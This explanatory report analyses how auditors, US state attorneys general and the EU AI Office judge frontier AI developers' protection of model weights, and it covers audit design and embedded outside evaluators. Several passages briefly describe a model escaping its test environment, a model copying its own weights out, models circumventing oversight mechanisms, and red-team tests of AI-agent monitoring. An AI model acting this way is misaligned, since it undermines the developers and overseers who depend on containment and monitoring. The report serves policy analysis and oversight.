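# Who judges whether an AI developer's security is adequate: auditors, state attorneys general and the EU AI Office

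## The security duties and the bodies that interpret them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have passed legislation that requires these companies to protect their models against theft and tampering. None of it lists specific security measures or sets a numerical standard. Instead, it requires "reasonable" or "adequate" protection, or refers to practices that the developer itself has published. So when a developer says that its model is well protected, someone outside the company has to assess whether the protection is adequate.

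A bill passed by the California Legislature but vetoed by the governor would have given independent auditors part of the job of judging whether an AI developer's security is adequate. State attorneys general make that judgment when they decide whether to sue. In Europe it falls to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. How much each body can decide depends first on the wording of the security duty it applies, and those duties require different things.

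### Four texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, contained the most demanding American wording on security, but it never became law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded adversary that combines hacking, physical entry and deception, typically to stay inside an organisation's systems and extract information. State intelligence services are the usual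 example. The other three duties don't specify how strong an attacker the developer must withstand.

SB 1047 set a duty to do what a sensible developer would have done about those risks and attackers, a standard that lawyers call reasonable care and courts apply case by case. The California Legislature listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The list applied to "reasonable care", while the security clause refers to "reasonable" protections, though a court would probably have used the list anyway. The comparison with rivals could have helped a badly protected company if the rest of the industry was badly protected too,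 but the mention of sophisticated attackers supports a stricter standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53* that the legislature dropped the vetoed bill's yearly audit and its security duty before training. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company works to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

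An attorney general enforcing SB 53 therefore checks whether the framework exists, whether it covers the security of model weights, and whether the company followed it. A framework that omits the weights fails. A company that promises modest protection and delivers it probably passes, while a rival with much better security risks enforcement if it falls short of a bolder promise. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislators observe that collective safety will partly depend on it.

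New York's law is now close to California's. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The first version would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its Assembly print, has no such ban and repeats California's clause on weights word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, whereas a New York framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them, so a vague document should be easier to attack in court in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the act, and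 might use them to explain how much detail is enough.

The European duty concerns the level of security a company achieves. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, the provider of a systemic-risk model must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If a company's security promises were too weak, keeping them would not satisfy the duty, and having tried hard would be little defense. But the duty does not require a company to guarantee security, so a successful theft would not by itself prove a breach.

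The Act only partly explains what "adequate" means. *Recital 115*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is explanatory and not binding, though courts use recitals to interpret the articles. It lists the dangers a provider should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It also says that protective measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which allows some of the case-by-case weighing used to judge reasonable care. It does not specify whether providers should plan for theft by amateurs or by foreign intelligence services. Until a European standard exists, providers may use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 to show that they comply. Those that do not must show that their alternative means are adequate, "for assessment by the Commission".

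### Theft of a model and escape by a model

All of these texts concern model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights and explained why a thief would want them before anything else. They hold the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies them needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Guarding copies is pointless once a developer has published a model's weights, which is why the two state laws use the word "unreleased".

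Weight security means protecting the model and its infrastructure against theft or tampering by outsiders or insiders. Containment means keeping a model under test from reaching systems it is not authorised to use. Either can fail without the other. An employee might steal the weights of a model that has never done anything unexpected, or a model might get from its test environment onto the internet and break into another company's server while its weights stay in place. The first enforcement actions, in 2026, depend on this distinction.

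The laws treat the theft of model weights and a model's escape from a test separately. In SB 53, the California Legislature made weight security and the risks from internal use separate topics of the developer's framework. The risks from internal use include "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York did the same. An attorney general who complains about an escaped test model would therefore rely mainly on a different part of the framework than in a theft case. The EU AI Act has a similar split, between the cybersecurity duty and a broader duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's text of the recital links cybersecurity to "malicious use or attacks", and a model that escapes a test on its own involves no attacker. The broader duty looks like the more natural basis for a containment case, though the recital also mentions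 circumvented safety measures, which the AI Office could cite to argue that the cybersecurity duty applies.

A model copying its own weights to an outside computer belongs to both. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat this as a distinct form of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the best-defended AI facilities. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of the problem, and their draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. Engineers can accept that, but lawyers face a further difficulty. The state laws refer to transfer by "internal or external parties", and neither law defines "party", so it is unclear whether software can be one.

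### Grading security by the attacker

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each level has a benchmark of example measures, from multifactor authentication at SL1 to a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security at SL5. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time. Thiergart and colleagues later set out requirements for SL5 alone, against an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*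 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) added five parallel levels for the know-how behind models, which can leak in a short conversation.

RAND warned against using this scale as a ready-made standard. It said its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and called deciding which real systems meet a level "challenging and even controversial". The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So the scale is more useful to a judge for identifying a company that lacks the basics than for confirming a company's claim to be safe from a foreign government. Cases about the most powerful models are likely to involve such a claim.

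Developers have also borrowed the scale, but loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which defines each security level as controls "generally aligned with" the RAND level of the same number. A footnote adds that the company means RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. To enforce a commitment like that under SB 53, an attorney general would have to judge whether the company's controls would stop a certain class of attacker, which is roughly the judgment the EU rules require. Whether a company has followed its own published practices is simple to judge only if those practices are specific, such as requiring two people to approve every access to the weights.

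### Four steps of judging

However a security duty is worded, judging whether a developer meets it takes four steps: choosing a standard, obtaining the facts, assessing them, and imposing a consequence. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can steal its weights over the network because the servers that hold them can send data out only very slowly.

The standard determines whom the limit has to stop. The same limit may be enough to stop an outside hacker but not an administrator who can switch it off. The company holds most of the facts needed to judge this. A published framework may mention the limit, but both state laws let developers redact what they need to for their own cybersecurity, and a description is weak evidence anyway. Anyone judging the limit would want to see the actual configuration, the access logs, the names of those who can change the setting and the results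 of attempts to get around it.

Assessing all this takes people who know how attackers work. RAND counted 38 methods of attack in nine categories and stressed that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. If a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine, the limit on the first machine does little to protect them. Finally, the consequence can range from a critical report to a fine or an order to take the model off the market. The four texts assign these steps to different parties.

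| Text | Standard | Facts | Assessment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Reasonable" protections, as auditor and court read the word | Auditor; Attorney General on request | Auditor, then Attorney General | Court, if the Attorney General sues |
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework | Attorney General; a state emergency office receives incident reports | Attorney General | Court, if the Attorney General sues |
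| RAISE Act | The developer's own framework, plus any state rules | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Attorney General | Court, if the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection, with the Code of Practice as a guide | AI Office | AI Office | European Commission, subject to court review |

### Who reads the words first and who decides last

The body that first interprets "reasonable" or "adequate" rarely has the final say. SB 1047's auditor would have had the least authority of these bodies, because it could only have found violations and recommended changes. Only a court could have ordered anything, and only after someone had sued.

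In California and New York, the attorney general interprets the law first, but only a court can impose the main civil penalties (at most $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York). Until a court agrees, an attorney general's view that a company broke the law is an allegation. If the attorney general thinks a developer's security was good enough, or lacks the staff to find out, nobody else can ask a court for those penalties. The California Legislature required that suits for penalties under SB 53 be "brought only by the Attorney General", and the New York State Legislature ruled out private suits under RAISE. If a company settles by paying or changing its practices, a court may never rule on what the duty required.

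The AI Office starts from a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, examine their models, require corrections and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions a company and the two sides try to resolve its concerns informally. Much of the early meaning of "adequate" may come from these talks, without any formal decision for a court to review. The Commission can impose a fine without a court's permission. The provider must then bring any challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine under Article 101 of the Act.

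## The yearly audit SB 1047 would have required

Under SB 1047, a private auditor would have checked every year whether each frontier developer was complying with the law, including its duty to secure its models. The auditor could not have imposed penalties, but its report would have given the Attorney General an outside account of the developer's defences, which otherwise only the developer could have described.

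### Hiring the auditor

The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to "retain" a third-party auditor annually from 1 January 2026. The developer would therefore have picked the auditor and presumably paid the fee. No state body would have had to approve the choice, and auditors would not have needed a licence. The audit had to be "independent", but the bill did not define the word, so it was unclear, for example, whether a firm could audit defences it had earlier helped the company design.

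The auditor would also have had to follow "best practices for auditors", a phrase the bill also left undefined. It most naturally means staying independent of the client, gathering enough evidence, and keeping records that support each finding. Written standards for financial and cybersecurity auditors cover these practices, and an auditor of AI companies could have used them. They would have helped the auditor decide how to run the audit, but not how well a company should protect model weights.

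California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, would have written binding, more detailed rules for auditors. The rules' stated purpose was to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. They had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. One seat on the board was for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and another for someone from the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

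The agency's deadline for issuing audit rules was 1 January 2027, a year after audits were to begin. Unless it finished early, auditors in 2026 would have had only "best practices" to follow. In the final text, the clause requiring auditors to follow the agency's rules also cites the wrong subdivision, the one on computing thresholds. A court would probably have ignored the mistake, because the bill's instructions to the agency refer to the audits clearly enough.

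By the same deadline, the agency would have had to publish guidance for developers, which could include "more specific components" of their duties. It might have explained what reasonable cybersecurity involves, but developers would only have had to consider it. Auditors would therefore have had binding rules on how to audit, but at most advice on how much security was enough.

### What the auditor would have seen and reported

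The audit would have covered nearly all of a developer's duties under the bill. Besides cybersecurity, the auditor would have checked the company's ability to shut a model down, its written safety protocol, its tests before release, its safeguards against catastrophic harm, and whether it reported safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

Developers would have had to give the auditor "unredacted materials as necessary" for the audit. "Materials" clearly includes documents such as security policies, access logs and test results, but less clearly includes permission to attack the company's network, which is how security testers find out whether a defence works. The agency's rules could have settled whether auditors would get that permission.

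The California Legislature listed four things the report had to contain: a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, any violations the auditor found, with recommendations, a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The assessment of internal controls had to cover whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The list did not include an overall verdict, so an auditor who found no violations could have described the company's defences at length, suggested improvements and signed the report without writing that the protections were reasonable.

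The developer would then have published the report, with any redactions reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Much of a security assessment could be redacted on those grounds, since a list of weak points is useful to a thief. The public might therefore have learned that an audit had taken place but little about what it found on security. The bill set no deadline for publication.

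The Attorney General would have received the same redacted copy automatically and the full report on request. A report disclosed in this way would have been exempt from California's public records law. Developers would have had to keep the full version while the model was available and for five years afterward. The Attorney General could also have requested the unredacted safety protocol. A yearly compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, would have had to include contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on to confirm its compliance.

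Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that audits would also help prevent unjustified redactions. The argument works for the safety protocol, because the auditor would have seen the full text and could have compared it with the published version. It is weaker for the audit report, which the developer would have redacted after the auditor finished. Only the Attorney General could have checked those redactions, by asking for the unredacted report.

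### Deciding whether security was reasonable

The hardest part of the audit would have been the cybersecurity clause, which required "reasonable" protections against sophisticated attackers without specifying who those attackers were.

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, watches its network closely and lets only ten engineers handle the files, but any one of the ten can make a copy alone. These measures might be enough against a criminal group working from abroad, but they are much weaker against an intelligence service that can bribe or threaten one engineer. The auditor would have had to decide whether the developer needed to plan for such a service, and then whether it was reasonable to expect the developer to require a second person's approval for copying the weights.

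The category of sophisticated attackers is also wide, covering both the routine state hacking of RAND's SL4 and the top-priority operations of SL5, the level RAND considered unachievable in 2024. If the clause had covered SL5 operations without limit, every developer would have failed its audit. The word "reasonable" presumably kept the duty within what a company could achieve, but the auditor would still have had to decide how capable an attacker the developer had to withstand, and two competent auditors could have decided differently.

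Timing would have made the judgment harder. Developers would have had to put protections in place before training started, and match them to the risks of a model that did not exist yet. An auditor reviewing those protections later would have had to judge them by the capabilities the developer should have expected, rather than by any that came as a surprise.

The auditor would also have had difficulty comparing the company with its rivals, which a court could do when judging reasonable care. An auditor with one client would have seen that client's full protocol but only redacted versions of its rivals' protocols.

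The bill's supporters presented the lack of detail as a benefit to companies. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said the bill did not prescribe specific ways to "attain adequate cybersecurity". That freedom would have let developers adopt better defences without waiting for the law to change, but it would also have left auditors without a checklist.

### Following the protocol and having a good one

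An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, which is a compliance audit, or whether the promise was good enough, which is an adequacy audit. Suppose a safety protocol requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. A compliance auditor would sample copies from the logs and check that each had two approvals. An adequacy auditor would ask whether two approvals would stop a serious attacker, who might have stolen both employees' passwords.

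SB 1047 would have required auditors to check both whether a developer followed its protocol and whether its security was adequate. The audit covered the whole section of the bill that set out developers' duties. One duty was to implement the protocol "as written", and the protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. But the same section required cybersecurity protections to be reasonable, whatever the protocol said. It also required the protocol to specify measures that, if successfully carried out, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. An auditor would therefore have had to report a violation even if the developer had fully followed a weak protocol.

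Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, read the clause the same way in an August letter to Governor Newsom. It pointed out that auditors would measure compliance with every requirement, including the language about "reasonable care", and found this worryingly ambiguous. A month earlier, in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) had proposed a narrower law, under which companies would have to publish a safety protocol but the state would not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any catastrophe, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, did not follow it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The quality of the protocol would matter in court after a catastrophe. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to delete the audit, but its proposal would have left the auditor little to check beyond whether the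 company followed its own protocol.

*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that under that proposal someone would still have to judge the quality of the protocol, and that if the courts did it, they would almost certainly have no experts in the field. Under the final bill, a court would have had at least the auditor's earlier opinion on the question.

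In practice, though, the bill favoured the compliance audit. An approval missing from a log is a clear violation that an auditor can prove. An auditor who called a client's security unreasonable would have to defend a debatable opinion against the company paying the fee. The auditor could avoid that by writing a recommendation instead, which the developer was free to ignore. Some supporters expected little more than compliance anyway. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

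### Penalties for developers and auditors

Only the Attorney General could have turned an audit finding into a penalty, by suing the developer. A first violation could have led to a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, valued at average cloud prices at the time of training. For later violations, the limit would have been 30 percent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's main threshold, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

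The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If thieves had copied a model's weights because the developer protected them poorly, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation caused the theft of property. If an auditor had found the same flaws before any theft, the Attorney General would have had to show an imminent danger. Even a developer that refused to hire an auditor would probably have escaped these penalties, because a missing audit does not by itself cause any of these harms.

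Without harm or imminent danger, the main remedy would have been an injunction, a court order to take or stop some action. Existing California law requires that the wrongful act threaten irreparable injury, a bar Calvin described as high but reachable. Anthropic still considered the power a possible "vector for overreach", since the Attorney General could use it to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred. An injunction would have been the most useful tool for addressing weak security found in an audit, because a judge could have ordered the company to fix the problem.

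The legislature added the harm condition in August 2024, after critics objected to enforcement before anything went wrong. The case against waiting for harm is that the largest disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of a company with $5 billion, which can pay for $1 billion of damage but not $400 billion. The threat of paying afterwards gives the company too little reason to prevent the bigger disaster. This argument applies well to stolen weights, because nobody can reliably get the copies back.

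Auditors would have faced much smaller penalties. They could not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in a report, and they would have been liable for intentionally or recklessly breaking the other audit rules. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave the penalty as $50,000 per violation. The final text limits penalties to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations, but it ties the $50,000 figure to a section about cloud computing providers. Its auditor penalty also cites the paragraph on publishing reports instead of the one on misrepresentation. An auditor who knowingly lied would probably still have been liable, because a knowing lie is an intentional breach of the audit rules.

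The bill would not have penalized an auditor who honestly but carelessly approved poor security. Auditors would therefore have had little legal reason to risk losing a client by being strict.

### How the clause changed between drafts

The audit was optional at first, then became a condition for releasing a model, and ended as a yearly report. Initially, a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division would have run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out amendments that made auditing mandatory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a model or making it available, so a private firm could have delayed a new model's release by refusing to sign.

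A few weeks later, the 3 July print of SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the certificate and the accreditation scheme with a yearly audit. The audits would still have started in 2028, and the Division would have issued guidance on how to conduct them. Developers would have sent the Division their latest audit report with a yearly certification under penalty of perjury. The July text's penalties of 10 and 30 percent did not depend on harm. Its cybersecurity clause also lacked the word "reasonable", which was added later and gave developers more room to argue that a protection was too expensive or disruptive to expect.

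In August the legislature removed the Division from the bill. The Government Operations Agency would have taken over its work on auditing and could have issued binding rules, where the Division could only have given guidance. The same amendments required the audit reports to be published and added penalties for auditors. By the final amendments on 22 August, a week before the bill passed, the first audits had been brought forward to 2026.

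| Version (2024) | Auditor | Start | Result of the audit | State body's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Accreditation optional | No date | No certificate required | Frontier Model Division accredits auditors |
| Committee version, June | Accredited | 2028 | Certificate needed before use or release | Frontier Model Division accredits auditors |
| 3 July | Any third-party auditor | 2028 | Yearly report, sent to the Division | Frontier Model Division issues guidance |
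| Final, August | Any third-party auditor | 2026 | Yearly report, published with redactions | Government Operations Agency issues binding rules |

These changes reduced auditors' power over developers and gave the state more control over auditors. They also left the Attorney General without the Division's specialist advice on possible violations, so under the final bill the Attorney General would have had to find the expertise to interpret a technical audit report elsewhere.

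### Reactions to the audit and the governor's veto

Supporters mostly defended the audit as part of a modest package. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and noted that its risk assessments resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. The committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Those incentives are a good reason to have an outsider check a company's claims, though an auditor hired and paid by the company has some of the same incentives.

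Anthropic, which by August thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, made the most specific comments on the audit. It listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. It wrote that the clause, if done well, could produce well-defined standards and a working market of auditors, but that poorly done audits could miss the core safety questions. In its July letter, it had said it distrusted state standards because the agencies had no experience of building frontier models and might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Part of that problem remained, because the bill would have given a state agency power over auditors.

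The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained of vague and possibly infeasible requirements backed by harsh penalties. None of the opponents quoted in the committee's analysis singled out the audit, but vague requirements would also have been a problem for auditors, who would have had to apply them first.

Newsom (2024) did not mention the audit in his veto message of 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed that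 developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "clear and enforceable" consequences.

All of those objections would have applied to a bill without an audit, so the veto is poor evidence that the governor opposed auditing. The successor bill, SB 53, still contained auditing requirements in August 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature removed them before the bill became law.

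## Whether private auditors can judge a frontier developer's security

SB 53 lets each frontier developer decide whether outsiders examine its defences. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that staff from outside research groups would work inside the companies, with access to internal systems. So private auditors could help judge security even without a law like SB 1047, provided they know how to assess the defences, can see enough of them, and are free to report what they find.

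### What a standard security audit checks

Companies of all kinds already buy security audits, and the two best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm, which applies criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes the system it wants examined and lists its controls, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitable for meeting the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period of months, for instance by picking 25 people who left and looking up when each one's access ended.

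ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification identifies its risks, decides which to accept, and chooses measures for the rest, checking its choices against 93 reference controls in the standard's annex. A certification body confirms that the company follows this process, and returns every year during the three years the certificate is valid.

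Either audit could find problems at a frontier developer, such as forgotten accounts or missing logs. But neither standard specifies which attackers the defences must stop. The SOC 2 criteria are general enough to fit both a payroll service and an AI laboratory. Under ISO 27001, a company can accept the risk that a foreign intelligence service will steal its model weights, as long as it follows its own stated method and records the decision. A clean result is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has the basic protections at the bottom of RAND's scale, but very little evidence about whether it meets SL4 or SL5.

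The company also chooses what the audit covers. A developer could get a clean SOC 2 report for the service its customers use while leaving out the research cluster where it trains new models. Readers would have to check the report's system description closely to notice that the audit didn't cover the unreleased weights.

### Testing defences by attacking them

Penetration testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission and within agreed limits. They can find flaws that an auditor reading documents would miss. Suppose a developer limits how fast data can leave the servers that store its model weights. An auditor might confirm that the limit is switched on, while a tester might discover that the nightly backup bypasses it.

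A successful break-in is strong evidence that the defences are too weak, at least against someone with the tester's skills, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they are adequate. Testers typically have a few weeks, do not bribe engineers or threaten their families, and have far fewer resources than the state attacker in the draft SL5 standard.

The closest published examples at frontier developers come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found several new weaknesses. Both exercises mainly tested how well the companies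 monitor their own AI agents, so they tell us more about containing those agents than about preventing theft. But they do show that one or two skilled people with inside access can find flaws the developer has missed. A state with thousands of times their resources would presumably find more.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires major financial firms to undergo a "threat-led" penetration test at least every three years. The testers attack the firm's live systems, using intelligence about who is likely to target it and imitating the methods of real attackers. A comparable test of a frontier developer would require up-to-date knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, so a private auditor would probably need their help to judge whether the developer is protected against those services.

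### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader kind of audit, designed for AI companies. It would cover four risk areas: information security, including model theft; deliberate misuse; unintended behaviour by AI systems; and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. The proposal therefore combines a compliance audit with an adequacy audit.

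The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because looking at only one part can mislead them. A test of the server that holds the weights would not reveal that a manager can waive its access rules. Audit conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them changed. Suppose an auditor finds that only ten engineers can reach the weights, and a month later the company copies them to a new data centre with its own staff. A yearly report of the kind SB 1047 required could stay wrong for eleven months. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release.

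They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
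| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level describes how much to trust the auditor's conclusion, while RAND's security levels describe how strong the defences are. A good AAL-2 audit could establish that a company has only SL2 security.

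If audits cannot reach the top two levels, every auditor has to trust some of what the company provides. This is a particular weakness when the threat is an insider. An auditor who reads exported access logs may be unable to tell whether an administrator deleted some entries before the export, and the company's managers might not know either.

The proposal's author list includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work from it. Its recommendations would also make their work harder by creating a body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. The paper notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

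Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, thinks the science of auditing is less developed than discussion of it suggests. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her argument about loss of control applies less well to weight security, because security testers have decades of practice and can check specific claims about who may copy the weights. Judging the defences against a very capable attacker remains hard.

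Yet most of the outside groups now entering AI companies specialise in the less settled subject. When METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026, it listed projects on autonomous capabilities, AI that improves AI, monitoring systems, risk assessments and AI incidents, but not on protecting model weights from theft. METR could hire people for that, but its existing expertise would not be enough to judge a company's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

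### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The company said it was giving this access because it cannot publish safety-relevant information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

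EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. This access is generous for studying how models behave, but it may be less useful for studying weight security, since an alignment researcher has no obvious need for the security team's list of unfixed weaknesses.

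Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Сизов gives the examples of customer data, attorney-client privileged communications, and information about model architectures. METR may comment publicly on the redactions and whether they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. The privilege category could matter in a security audit because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a break-in, partly to keep the findings confidential.

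OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on the assessment: model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. Each group has its own agreement and subject:

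| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a further test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records from that run |
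| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

None of these subjects is weight security. An assessor could work for months at OpenAI without checking who can copy a model.

The agreements also limit what the assessors can publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,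 and it may disclose any refusal to confirm. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which can be sensible in security work because a company needs time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it.

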